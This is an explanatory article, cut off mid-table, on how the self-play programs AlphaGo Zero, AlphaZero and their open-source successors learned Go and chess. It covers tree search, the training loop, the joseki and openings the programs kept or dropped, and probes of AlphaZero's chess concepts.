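# Strategies that self-play programs found in Go and chess, and what human players learned from them

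## How self-play programs learn, and what a human prior is

Self-play trains a game program on games it plays against itself. In 2017 DeepMind, the artificial-intelligence laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published two programs that learned this way, without any human games: AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained separately for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both started from random moves and became stronger than the best programs before them. Some of their play matched conventions that people had built up over centuries, but they also chose moves and plans that people had rarely or never chosen in comparable positions. Go and chess players have since studied these differences.

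### Go, chess and their openings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones stay where they are placed, but a player who fills the last empty point next to a connected group of the opponent's stones removes the whole group from the board. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the paper that introduced the open-source program KataGo, gives the scoring in a footnote. Players get one point for every intersection they occupy or surround at the end, and the second player also receives a compensation, called komi, of typically 7.5 points. The half point rules out draws.

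Go games usually start in the corners, where two edges of the board help enclose territory, so surrounding it takes the fewest stones. A joseki is an established sequence of moves in a corner that players consider fair to both sides. Often one side gets secure territory in the corner while the other gets a wall of stones facing the centre, which may be worth as much later in the game.

The aim in chess is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop. Games between strong players often end in draws. Chess openings have names and long published variations, and they are based on a few general principles: bringing the pieces out, fighting for the centre, and getting the king to safety.

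Conventions of this kind develop slowly. A strong player tries a move, opponents look for a reply that punishes it, and if nobody finds one, the move goes into books and lessons, where the next generation learns it before being able to judge it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes human Go knowledge as distilled from millions of games over thousands of years. This process weeds out many bad moves, but it can also reject good ones, because once teachers call a move bad, hardly anyone plays it in serious games, and little evidence can emerge in its favor. It is hard to tell from game records alone how much of a move's popularity is due to its quality and how much to players copying one another.

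Brute calculation cannot settle which conventions are right, because chess and Go have too many possible sequences of moves. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. This gives roughly 10¹²³ sequences of moves for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go.

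### Policy prior, value estimate and tree search

A program therefore has to cut down the tree of possibilities, which it can do in depth and in breadth. To cut the depth, it uses a value estimate to judge a position without playing the game out. The value estimate is a neural network's prediction of the game's result from a given position, here on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). In a game without draws, a value of 0.40 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. To cut the breadth, the program uses a policy prior to decide which moves to focus on. The policy prior is the set of probabilities that the trained network gives to the legal moves before any search. If the designers trained the network to predict moves from human games, this is a human-data prior.

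Tree search combines the two by looking ahead through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many short simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position the search has not seen before. The network evaluates this position once, producing a value estimate and a policy prior for the moves from there. The search then adds the position to the tree and uses the value estimate to update the average value of every move on the path to it. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs, which instead judged positions by playing them out to the end with fast, partly random moves ("rollouts").

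At each step down the tree, the simulation takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is a position and a is a legal move in it. Q(s,a) is the average of the value estimates that the search has collected after playing a, from the point of view of the player to move at s. Q starts at 0 for an untried move. P(s,a) is the policy prior of the move. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have played a from s, and N(s) is the sum of N(s,a) over all moves at s. The constant k sets the weight of the prior relative to the values.

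The part after the plus sign is a bonus for exploration. It is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits accumulate, so in a long search the choice of move depends mainly on the values. Wu points out that if all moves have the same value, the visits are roughly proportional to the prior. A search therefore departs from the prior only where it finds a difference in value.

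### The training loop

Without training, the network's priors and values are noise. AlphaGo Zero's loop turns them into something useful in the following steps.

1. From the current position, the program runs a tree search with its latest accepted network. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training, AlphaZero 800.
2. The visit counts become move probabilities, π(a), proportional to N(a) raised to the power 1/τ. The number τ is a "temperature". At τ = 1 a move with a third of the visits has a one-in-three chance; as τ approaches 0 the most visited move always wins. AlphaGo Zero kept τ at 1 for the first 30 moves of a training game, so that the games differed from one another, and close to 0 afterwards.
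3. The program draws a move from π, plays it, and repeats the search for the other side until the game is over. The rules then give the result z: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in AlphaZero, 0 for a draw.
4. For every position in the game the program stores the position, the search probabilities π and the result z as seen by the player to move.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its policy prior moves towards π and its value estimate towards z.
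6. The new network guides the next games. In AlphaGo Zero it first had to beat the current best network by a margin of more than 55% over 400 games; AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest parameters.

Step 5 minimises a single quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The symbol θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The value estimate is v, and (z − v)² is its squared error against the actual result, z. The sum runs over the legal moves, where p(a) is the policy prior of each move, and the whole term is smallest when p equals the search probabilities π. The last term, in which c is a small constant, penalises large parameters and discourages the network from memorising its training games.

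Silver and colleagues explain that self-play improves the network because the search usually selects much stronger moves than the prior it started from. The network learns to imitate the search, so the next search starts from a better prior. The loss uses neither human moves nor the margin of victory, so a Go game won by half a point trains the network in the same way as one won by fifty.

### A move with a prior of 1%

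This example applies the selection formula to invented numbers. A position has two sensible moves. Move A is the habitual one, with a prior of 99%, and leads to positions worth 0.10. Move B has a prior of 1% and leads to positions worth 0.40, though no simulation has tried it yet. We assume that k is 1, the values stay constant, and the search runs for 800 simulations, beginning with A.

The first 260 simulations all go through A. After 100 of them, A scores 0.10 + 0.99 × 10 / 101, or about 0.20, while B, still unvisited, scores 0.01 × 10, or 0.10. A's bonus shrinks and B's grows as the simulations continue, and after 260 B's score passes A's. Simulation 261 goes through B and returns a value of 0.40, which raises B's score to about 0.48, compared with 0.16 for A. All the remaining simulations go through B, and the final count is 260 visits to A and 540 to B.

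The training target for B is therefore 67.5%, against a prior of 1%. The policy part of the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 3.1 with the old prior and would fall to 0.63 if the network matched the target. One round of training will not close the gap, because the network also has to fit millions of other positions. Suppose the next network gives B a prior of 20%. In the next search, B gets its first visit at the sixth simulation instead of the 261st and ends with about 90% of the 800 visits, so the target rises again. The results of games in which the program played B also correct the value estimates. If B loses more often than its value of 0.40 implies, its value falls, which reduces its visits and then its prior.

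This can go wrong if the search is too short or an early evaluation is mistaken. With a budget of 200 simulations, B would have received no visits, and the next network would have learned to give it an even lower prior. If the first evaluation of B had mistakenly come out at −0.20, B would have received only that one visit out of 800.

AlphaGo Zero partly addresses the first problem by mixing random noise into the prior at the root of each self-play search. The mix is 75% network probabilities and 25% noise. If the noise gave B 10%, B's prior for that search would rise to 3.25%, and the search would first visit B at simulation 53.

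The noise does little to solve the second problem. Wu reports from informal tests that a good move suggested by the noise may look bad on its first evaluation, so the search drops it. To fix this, KataGo gives every root move that the search has tried a minimum number of visits, then removes the surplus visits from the training target unless the move turned out to be good. A discredited joseki stays out of human play for a similar reason. Players expect it to be bad, so they seldom try it and get little evidence that could change their minds.

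### Which inputs came from people

*Learning to Play*, a 2026 textbook, notes that nobody had found successful hand-written rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from game databases or self-play. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, used both. The later programs used only self-play, though people still gave them more than the rules of the game.

| Input | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017 preprint, 2018 paper) |
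|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 30 million positions from the KGS Go server | none | none |
| Policy prior used in search | network trained to predict human moves | self-play | self-play |
| Value estimate | self-play games of a policy that began as the human-move predictor | self-play | self-play |
| Rollouts | fast policy trained on human moves, using hand-made patterns | none | none |
| Description of the board | stones plus hand-made features | stones, recent history, side to move | pieces or stones, recent history, counters that the rules require |
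| Rules of the game | supplied | supplied | supplied |
| Board symmetries | supplied | supplied | not used |
| Architecture | convolutional network | convolutional network with residual blocks | same as AlphaGo Zero |
| Tuning | search constants, weight of the rollouts | search constants optimised for Go | AlphaGo Zero's settings, with few exceptions |

AlphaGo's search used a prior trained to imitate human moves. Silver and colleagues had also trained a stronger policy by reinforcement learning (training on wins and losses), which won more than 80% of its games against the imitator. Yet AlphaGo played better with the imitator as its prior. They presume this is because people choose a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo's value estimate also depended indirectly on human games, because the policy that generated its training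 games started from the imitator's parameters. AlphaGo Master, a version from early 2017, used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm, but its training began with human games and it kept the hand-made features.

Silver and colleagues list the human knowledge that remained in AlphaGo Zero. The program is given the full rules and uses them during its search to work out the position after each move. It also has a scoring procedure suited to unfinished games. Its network takes the board as a 19 by 19 grid. Because Go looks the same under rotation and reflection, each training position can be used in eight orientations. The network's architecture came from image recognition, and an automatic procedure tuned the search constants for strength in self-play. Earlier programs all had a rule against filling in their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn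 not to do this.

AlphaZero's list omits the symmetries, which chess and shogi lack. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero used AlphaGo Zero's settings for all three games, except that the exploration noise was scaled to the typical number of legal moves. The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), names the learning-rate schedule (how large the training adjustments are at each stage) as a further exception. It also reports that AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero with the same number of training steps, so AlphaZero remained strong without the symmetries.

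The contrast with older chess programs is much larger. AlphaZero had no hand-made features for judging positions and no opening book, which is a stored collection of opening lines. Stockfish, its opponent in 2017, judged positions by hand-made features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety, and programs of its type take their first moves from an opening book.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". This is fair as a description of strategy, because none of the remaining inputs specifies which openings are good. The architecture is a less neutral input, because it affects what a network learns easily. Convolutional layers combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which suits Go, where captures depend on adjacent points, better than chess, where a queen can cross the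 board in one move. Even in Go, Wu found that layers which summarise the whole board greatly improved the later stages of KataGo's training.

Much of the later evidence comes from open-source successors. KataGo learns Go by self-play from random moves, but it also uses game-specific inputs and extra training targets, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes it as the strongest publicly available Go program of its time. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto began Leela Zero, a volunteer-trained reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, in 2017. Leela Chess Zero, adapted from Leela Zero in 2018, is a similar reconstruction of AlphaZero's chess program.

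### What "outside the human prior" can mean

Writers who call a program's move inhuman may have any of three claims in mind, and the evidence for each is different.

The move may be improbable under a model of human play. Measuring this requires naming the model, the population it learned from and a threshold. The population matters because a model can predict one group's moves better than another's. When Silver and colleagues trained a network on amateur games from the KGS server, its top choice matched the move played in 60.4% of positions from other KGS games, but in only 54.3% of positions from professional games. The threshold matters because people play something other than such a model's top choice in about 40% of positions, so a move has to rank far below second to count as a departure from human play.

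The move may also be unrecorded, which means that no game in a given database contains it in that position. This is informative early in the game, when thousands of players have reached the same position and chosen other moves, but it means very little later. Chess has 10¹²³ possible sequences of moves, so almost every long game reaches positions that nobody has seen, and an obvious recapture in one of them is unrecorded but highly probable. In Go, whether a move counts as unrecorded also depends on whether one compares whole boards or single corners, because a new whole-board position can consist of four familiar corners.

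Finally, players may lack the concepts to express the reason for the move. They can record it as a coordinate but may not have a general idea of when to choose it. This is the hardest claim to establish, because a commentator's failure to find an explanation does not prove that there is none, and players develop new concepts as they study new games.

Ten hours into its training, AlphaGo Zero's most frequent corner sequence involved the 1-1 point, the extreme corner of the board. A model of competent human play would give this move a probability close to zero. Yet ordinary Go concepts are enough to explain why the move is bad, since a stone there touches only two other points and surrounds almost nothing. A move can therefore be improbable under a model of human play without being good or hard to express in human concepts.

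Improbability is the only one of the three properties that directly affects the search. If the program in the worked example had a prior learned from human games, the 1% given to move B would reflect how rarely people play it, and a search of 200 simulations without added noise would never try move B.

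## What AlphaGo Zero kept, dropped and found in Go

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, both times from random play. The first run took about three days and 4.9 million self-play games. The second used a network roughly twice as deep and took about 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues published games and corner sequences from different stages of the first run, so Go players could see when the program found ideas they already knew and when it moved on to others.

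### The order in which Go knowledge appeared

The benchmark for AlphaGo Zero's first run was AlphaGo Lee. That version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

| Hours of training | What Silver and colleagues observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Random moves |
| 3 | Greedy capturing of stones, as in a human beginner's games |
| 10 | A weak move at the 1-1 point is part of the most frequent corner sequence |
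| 19 | The basics of life and death (whether a group can avoid capture), influence and territory |
| Within 24 | Stronger than a player of the same design trained on human games |
| 36 | Stronger than AlphaGo Lee |
| 47 | The 3-3 invasion is the most frequent corner sequence |
| 70 | A balanced game with several fights, which White wins by half a point |
| 72 | 100 wins in 100 games against AlphaGo Lee |

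The program learned in few hours but over many games. Assuming an even rate, it played about 68,000 games an hour, so it had played some 200,000 by the beginner-like game at hour 3. A person playing ten games a day would need about 56 years to play that many.

By the end of its training, AlphaGo Zero had learned most of what a Go textbook teaches, including openings, tactics, capturing races, the endgame and ko, in which the two sides could recapture single stones forever if the rules allowed it. It came to understand ladders only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

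In a ladder, the attacker leaves a stone with only one empty point next to it. The defender extends to that point, which gives the chain two empty points. The attacker fills one of them, and the exchange repeats one step further along the diagonal. If nothing is in the way, the chain runs into the edge of the board and the attacker captures all of it. If one of the defender's own stones lies on the diagonal, the chain connects to it and escapes, leaving the attacker with a trail of weak stones.

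Silver and colleagues call the delay surprising. A likely cause is the length of ladders. A ladder across the whole board takes dozens of moves, and the result can depend on a single stone near the opposite corner. The search could look that far ahead only if the policy prior already gave the right moves high probability, and the prior could learn those moves only from searches that had looked that far. A human beginner avoids this problem because a teacher can point along the diagonal and explain that a stone there decides the outcome.

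### The joseki timeline

Silver and colleagues took five joseki (corner sequences) that are common in professional play and noted when each first occurred in self-play, treating rotated and mirrored copies as the same sequence. All five appeared during the three days. They are labelled "small avalanche", "attach and draw back", "knight's move pincer", "5-3 point press" and "pincer 3-3 point".

The first appearance of a joseki in training games is weak evidence that the program had learned it. The program chose the first 30 moves of each game partly at random, so over millions of games a sequence can occur by luck. Frequency is more informative, and at its peak the most common of the five joseki was more than a hundred times as frequent as the rarest.

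The second method was to find the most frequent corner sequence at each stage of training. Five sequences were the most frequent at some point. At hour 10 it was one that used the 1-1 point, which the program later stopped playing. At hour 47 it was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also played.

The 3-3 invasion starts from a lone stone on the 4-4 point, four lines from both edges, which faces the centre and leaves room underneath. The invader plays there, the defender blocks on one side, and the invader extends on the other. The invader usually lives in the corner with a small territory, while the defender gets a wall of stones facing outwards. Human players knew these moves well but seldom invaded early in the game, when the board is still open and a wall can be most useful. *AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, on the website 361points, calls the failure to invade under a lone 4-4 stone the biggest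 blind spot in human Go. The timeline understates this departure because it shows a familiar corner sequence, when the new part was the early timing, which professionals have since adopted.

AlphaGo Zero later found and preferred a new variation of the invasion, apparently the one labelled "3-3 point knight's move". In this variation, the defender answers the invader's extension from a distance, with a stone placed as a knight moves in chess. The more natural human answer is the hane, which bends tightly around the front of the invader's stones.

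Leela Zero, the volunteer-trained reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, went through a similar change. In 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version*, the hane appears about a third of the way through training, peaks at about two thirds and then declines. The knight's move replaces it from about three quarters.

361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* (2018) counts corner patterns of 2 to 12 stones, ignoring move order, in up to 1,000 games from each of about 110 successive versions of Leela Zero. The 3-3 invasion was extremely rare in the first third of the versions, then became the most common pattern, at about 5% of the patterns in one version. Leela Zero also began using a standard human way of guarding a corner, two stones with one empty point between them. This pattern reached about 2%, then declined as the program began to leave two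 empty points instead. The 1-1 invasion still appeared in later versions, at about one in 250,000 patterns, which 361points attributes to the random choice of early moves.

Leela Zero copied AlphaGo Zero's method, so it could share any bias in that method. But since the 3-3 invasion became more common in both programs' play, its rise is unlikely to have been an accident of one training run.

### A corner sacrifice and a discarded wedge

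Uberdude (2017), in the forum thread *AlphaGo Zero: Learning from scratch*, described a corner sequence that was new to professional play. Uberdude is the screen name of a British amateur player of 4-dan rank, which is strong for an amateur. The source was a set of 20 games between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, the version that had started from human games. The sequence begins like this:

1. Black has a stone on the 4-4 point, and White plays nearby on one side of it (an "approach").
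2. Black plays a pincer, a stone on the far side of White's, which limits White's room along that edge.
3. White approaches from the other side too.
4. Black attaches a stone to the second white stone, on the side facing the centre.

Here a human White would normally enter the corner. In the new sequence, White bends around the attached stone, Black cuts the white stones apart, and White sacrifices three of them. Black captures the three and has a solid group that White can hardly kill. In return, White can make threats on the outside that Black has to answer, because Black's surrounding stones have a weak point where White could cut.

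Uberdude found the sequence in 8 of the 20 games and nowhere in an online database of professional games. AlphaGo Zero always took the side that captures, and it won seven of the eight. Uberdude concludes that both programs evaluated the sequence as at least even for their own side, and that AlphaGo Zero's evaluation was probably more accurate because it was the stronger player. The seven wins add little to this argument, because AlphaGo Zero also won 10 of the 12 games without the sequence (17 of 20 overall, according to the results that Silver and colleagues printed).

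AlphaGo Zero also seems to have dropped an old human move. When a 4-4 stone has enemy stones on both sides, human players traditionally defended it with a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones. 361points traces the resulting shape back to a game from 1881 and reports it in recent professional games from China, Korea and Japan. In the published games, AlphaGo Zero never played the wedge and preferred to attach a stone to one of the attacking stones.

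361points suggests that the wedge leaves the defender without eye shape (a formation that can easily make eyes). One of the stones also ends up too close to the others to do much. Other patterns fit this explanation. In about five of the 20 published games against AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Zero left an approach unanswered and AlphaGo Lee invaded at the 3-3 point. Each time, AlphaGo Zero sacrificed a stone to capture the invader, which gave it secure eyes and some territory while AlphaGo Lee got the outside. In another common opening, where people usually make a slower knight's move, AlphaGo Zero played in direct contact with an opposing stone and soon had a living group, although this strengthened its opponent towards the centre. Uberdude also remarks that AlphaGo programs tend to value solid, living groups highly.

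The analysts supplied these reasons themselves, since the program outputs only move probabilities and a value estimate. The missing wedge is also weaker evidence than it looks, because in match play the program takes the move with the most visits, so a slightly worse move may never appear. 361points allows for this and leaves open whether the program tried the wedge early in training and gave it up.

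### Predicting professionals and beating their imitator

Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on amateur games from KGS, to separate the effect of self-play from that of the design. They tested how well both kinds of network predicted the moves and results of professional games. A move counted as predicted if it was the network's top choice. The error for results was the squared difference between the network's value estimate and the actual result, divided by four.

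| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error on results |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better than the self-play networks at predicting moves but worse at predicting who would win. In the main text of their manuscript, Silver and colleagues write that it was also better at predicting results, but this contradicts their own figures. Its error in predicting results was 0.207, compared with 0.177 for the three-day self-play network. A network that rated every position even would have an error of 0.25.

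The comparison of results is slightly unfair to the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues gave the value error only a hundredth of its usual weight in training, to keep the network from memorising the outcomes of games. The games were also played by amateurs, who are more likely than professionals to lose from good positions.

In actual games, the self-play program overtook the human-trained player within 24 hours. Both used tree search, so the difference came from the networks. The experiment does not show how much of that difference came from the moves the networks suggested and how much from their value estimates.

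The self-play network was worse at predicting professional moves than its human-trained counterpart, even though it was the stronger player. Weak players predict these moves badly because they do not understand them, but that cannot explain the stronger network's errors. It must have learned to prefer different moves, and Silver and colleagues infer that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

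Some of these differences may not affect playing strength. Suppose two moves are equally good, and professionals choose the first 70% of the time and the second 30%. A network trained to imitate people will predict the first move and be right 70% of the time. A self-play network, which does not learn from human games, may settle on the second move and be right only 30% of the time, without playing any better or worse. The gap of 5.3 percentage points is therefore evidence that the self-play network departed from human play, but it does not show that every unusual choice was an improvement.

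The test also measured only the policy prior. The search may lead to a different move from the prior's first choice, so these percentages do not show how often the full program would have played the same move as the professionals.

### The matches against earlier versions

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Lee that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the conditions of the 2016 match. Each side had two hours plus three extra periods of 60 seconds, and the games used Chinese scoring with a komi of 7.5 points. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. AlphaGo Lee ran on many machines with 48 TPUs and had trained for several months.

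AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games. If the games were independent, a player with a true winning rate below 97% would do this less than one time in twenty. Of the 20 games that Silver and colleagues printed, 16 ended in resignation and the other four were decided by half a point or a point and a half. Narrow wins are expected from a program whose training ignored the margin of victory. Later, the version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11 under the same time limits.

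AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weaker evidence about human data than it appears, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. Silver and colleagues measured the design's effect by training four networks on the same set of self-play games. Moving from plain convolutional layers to residual blocks added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy prior and the value estimate in one network added around 600 more, even though it made the network slightly less accurate at predicting professional moves. A 200-point lead gives a player a 75% chance of winning, so either change alone would have made one player a clear favourite. The comparison with the human-trained network of the same design is better evidence of what self-play contributed.

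### How far "without human knowledge" goes

The phrase "without human knowledge" in the title of the AlphaGo Zero paper describes what went into the program, but much of what it learned was already familiar to human players. After three days of self-play, the network's first choice matched the professional's move in 49% of positions from professional games, compared with less than 1% for choosing at random among the legal moves. Some of this agreement comes from positions with one obvious move, such as saving a large group from capture.

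The larger network agreed with professionals slightly more often than the smaller one, 51.3% of the time against 49.0%. It was also trained for longer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of size. Still, the figures give no sign that the program kept moving away from human play as it got stronger.

This overlap is evidence about human conventions, because AlphaGo Zero had no human games to copy. Where it found the same moves as humans and kept playing them, the most likely common cause is the rules of the game. Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association make this point in their half of a commentary in *Nature*. The computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote the other half, *A big step for AI*. Okun and Jackson think the results suggest that centuries of human play "have not been wholly wrong".

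Okun and Jackson find that AlphaGo Zero's play matches human play most closely in the openings and endgames, and they call some of its middle-game judgements "truly mysterious". Human conventions probably work best where situations repeat. Openings recur from game to game, and late in the game the board breaks up into small areas that players can calculate. Middle-game positions are nearly always new, so players rely on general principles and judgement.

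AlphaGo Zero approached and enclosed corners as people do, but it invaded at the 3-3 point much earlier and often continued differently, so the remark that its openings had "converged on ours" needs some qualification. Human players had found most of the right moves in the corner but were less reliable about when to play them and how to continue.

The moves that AlphaGo Zero shared with human players are not necessarily the best ones. AlphaGo Zero tested its moves only against itself, and if neither the program nor people knew how to punish a bad move, both would have kept playing it.

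## What AlphaZero kept, dropped and found in chess

AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself, and overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest engines of the time, after about four hours. It learned the openings people play most and many of the concepts people use to judge a position. Chess players were more struck by games in which it gave up material for advantages that took dozens of moves to matter.

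### Openings taken up and dropped

Chess players name a square by its column, a to h from White's left, and its row, 1 to 8 from White's side. "1. e4" means that White starts by moving a pawn to e4, and "1...e5" means that Black replies by moving a pawn to e5.

In a 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues plotted how often AlphaZero chose the 12 most popular human openings during its training. Each opening appeared more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero discovered all 12 by itself and played each frequently, but it later largely stopped playing some of them. According to the chess trainer Alberto Chueca, the French Defence (1. e4 e6) was AlphaZero's favourite early in training, but its use fell almost to zero after about two hours. The Caro-Kann Defence (1. e4 c6) declined in the same way.

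Chueca concludes that AlphaZero refuted the French, but its match results do not support this. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish from each of the 12 openings, 50 with each colour. The Spanish grandmaster Illescas (2018) reprints the results, of which these are a selection:

| Opening | AlphaZero as White (won, drawn, lost) | AlphaZero as Black (won, drawn, lost) |
|---|---|---|
| English Opening | 20, 30, 0 | 8, 40, 2 |
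| Queen's Gambit | 16, 34, 0 | 1, 47, 2 |
| King's Indian Defence | 16, 34, 0 | 0, 48, 2 |
| Sicilian Defence with 2...d6 | 17, 32, 1 | 4, 43, 3 |
| French Defence | 39, 11, 0 | 4, 46, 0 |

AlphaZero won 39 of its 50 games as White against the French Defence, which fits the idea that the opening is difficult for Black. But it lost none of its 50 games playing the French as Black. The opening may be slightly worse than the alternatives, which could be enough to make it disappear from self-play, because each round of training reinforces the move with the higher value.

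AlphaZero can even drop a move that is about as good as the alternative. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues retrained the program from different random starting networks for *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). Their 2021 preprint compares four runs on the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White brings a bishop to b5 on the third move. Black's two main replies are the traditional 3...a6 and the Berlin Defence, 3...Nf6. Two of the networks gave the Berlin a prior of 93% and 89%, the other two gave 3...a6 a prior of 89% and 86%, and none gave the reply it rejected more than 8%.

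McGrath and colleagues see no major difference in quality between the two replies. So a prior of 90% can be an accident of one training run, and how often AlphaZero plays an opening is weak evidence of how much better the opening is. Human players long considered the Berlin slightly worse for Black, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's co-authors, championed it at the top level.

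### Many first moves or one

The variety of White's first moves changed in opposite directions over human chess history and over AlphaZero's training. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety by the entropy of the moves, which is low if nearly everyone plays the same move and high if the choices are spread evenly. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to an even choice among 2ᴴ moves.

| White's first move | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
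|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million training steps, three runs | 2.76 to 3.02 | about 7 to 8 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | about 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | about 3.7 |

Nearly all the earliest recorded games begin with 1. e4. Players later added 1. d4, which was slightly more popular in the early twentieth century, and then more flexible moves such as 1. c4 and 1. Nf3. AlphaZero instead began with all 20 legal first moves and dropped the bad ones.

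Part of the contrast arises because an untrained network starts with the highest possible entropy, so training could only lower it. Random noise and random move choices in AlphaZero's training games also keep some probability on every first move, so the figures overstate the variety in its preferences. The human figure for 1400–1800 is based on only 135 games.

AlphaZero narrowed its opening choices quickly. The prior stayed roughly uniform for the first 25,000 training steps, and then 1. e4 became a standard move within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. By 60,000 steps, the combined share of the prior for four replies to it (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) had risen from 20% to 80%. After 1. e4 e5, the network learned both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3, then dropped 2. d4 almost as quickly. Human players also treat 2. Nf3 as the standard move.

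### Reading human concepts from the network

AlphaZero's output does not show whether it uses concepts such as king safety, so McGrath and colleagues looked for these inside the network with linear probes, which work as follows:

1. The researchers define a concept as a function that assigns a number to every position. Whether a player still has both bishops gives 1 or 0. For broader concepts, such as king safety, they use the scores that Stockfish 8 computes.
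2. They feed up to 100,000 positions from human games into the network and record its activations, the 16,384 numbers that each layer passes on to the next.
3. They look for a weighted sum of these activations, w·z + b, that comes as close as possible to the concept's values. Here z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. A penalty on the weights forces the probe to rely on few activations. The network itself does not change.
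4. They test the sum on 30,000 positions that the probe has not seen. For concepts with a range of values, the score is r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

McGrath and colleagues repeated this for each of the network's 20 layers and for versions saved throughout training. They also ran the probes on the raw description of the board and on an untrained network. If a probe does well there, the concept was easy to compute anyway, so the probe's success isn't evidence that the network learned it.

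Probes could detect many concepts in the network from around 32,000 training steps, about when the standard openings appeared. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation was inaccurate at first, began to improve after 16,000 steps, and reached an r² above 0.75 in the middle layers by 64,000.

A concept can be readable without affecting how the program judges a position, so McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from a handful of Stockfish's concepts. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, began to matter at 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) mattered from 32,000 steps onward. The weights of the individual pieces approached the usual textbook values after about 128,000 steps: 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

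Kramnik's observations fit this order. McGrath and colleagues gave him random samples of 100 games between versions from different stages of training, before he had seen their measurements. He thought the version from 16,000 steps lost to the one from 32,000 because it misjudged material in complex positions, and that the version from 32,000 lost to the one from 64,000 mainly because it misjudged king safety. By 128,000 steps the program was much better at judging which attacks would work, and it sometimes accepted its predecessor's sacrifices, defended and won.

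Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, which win material or force mate within a few moves, before long-term planning. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to shallow search early in training, when the prior is so even that the search spreads over many moves and cannot look far ahead. AlphaGo Zero may have learned ladders late for the same reason. But the evidence in chess is thin. When the versions from 32,000 and 64,000 training steps played each other, the later one led by 365 Elo points from tactical openings and 343 from quiet ones, a small difference.

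The probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined, so they reveal much more about what AlphaZero kept than about what it discovered. McGrath and colleagues also stress that the probes show correlation, not causation. The network may, for example, compute something else that usually accompanies king safety.

Failed probes are even harder to interpret. Many of the concepts that the probes did not detect concern pawns, but AlphaZero may still use them. There are more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, so a probe limited to a few activations may miss these concepts. DeepMind (2018) also lists pawn structure among the human themes that AlphaZero discovered by itself.

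Some disagreements with Stockfish also arise because the two programs handle unfinished exchanges differently. The most extreme errors of the probe for Stockfish's overall score included 12 positions that the probe rated much better for White than Stockfish did. White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore unfinished exchanges because its search plays them out first, while AlphaZero's network has to judge positions before the exchanges are finished.

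### The matches against Stockfish

The games that made AlphaZero famous come from two sets of matches against Stockfish 8, which had won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in 2016.

| | First match (2017) | Main match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 processor threads | 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC |
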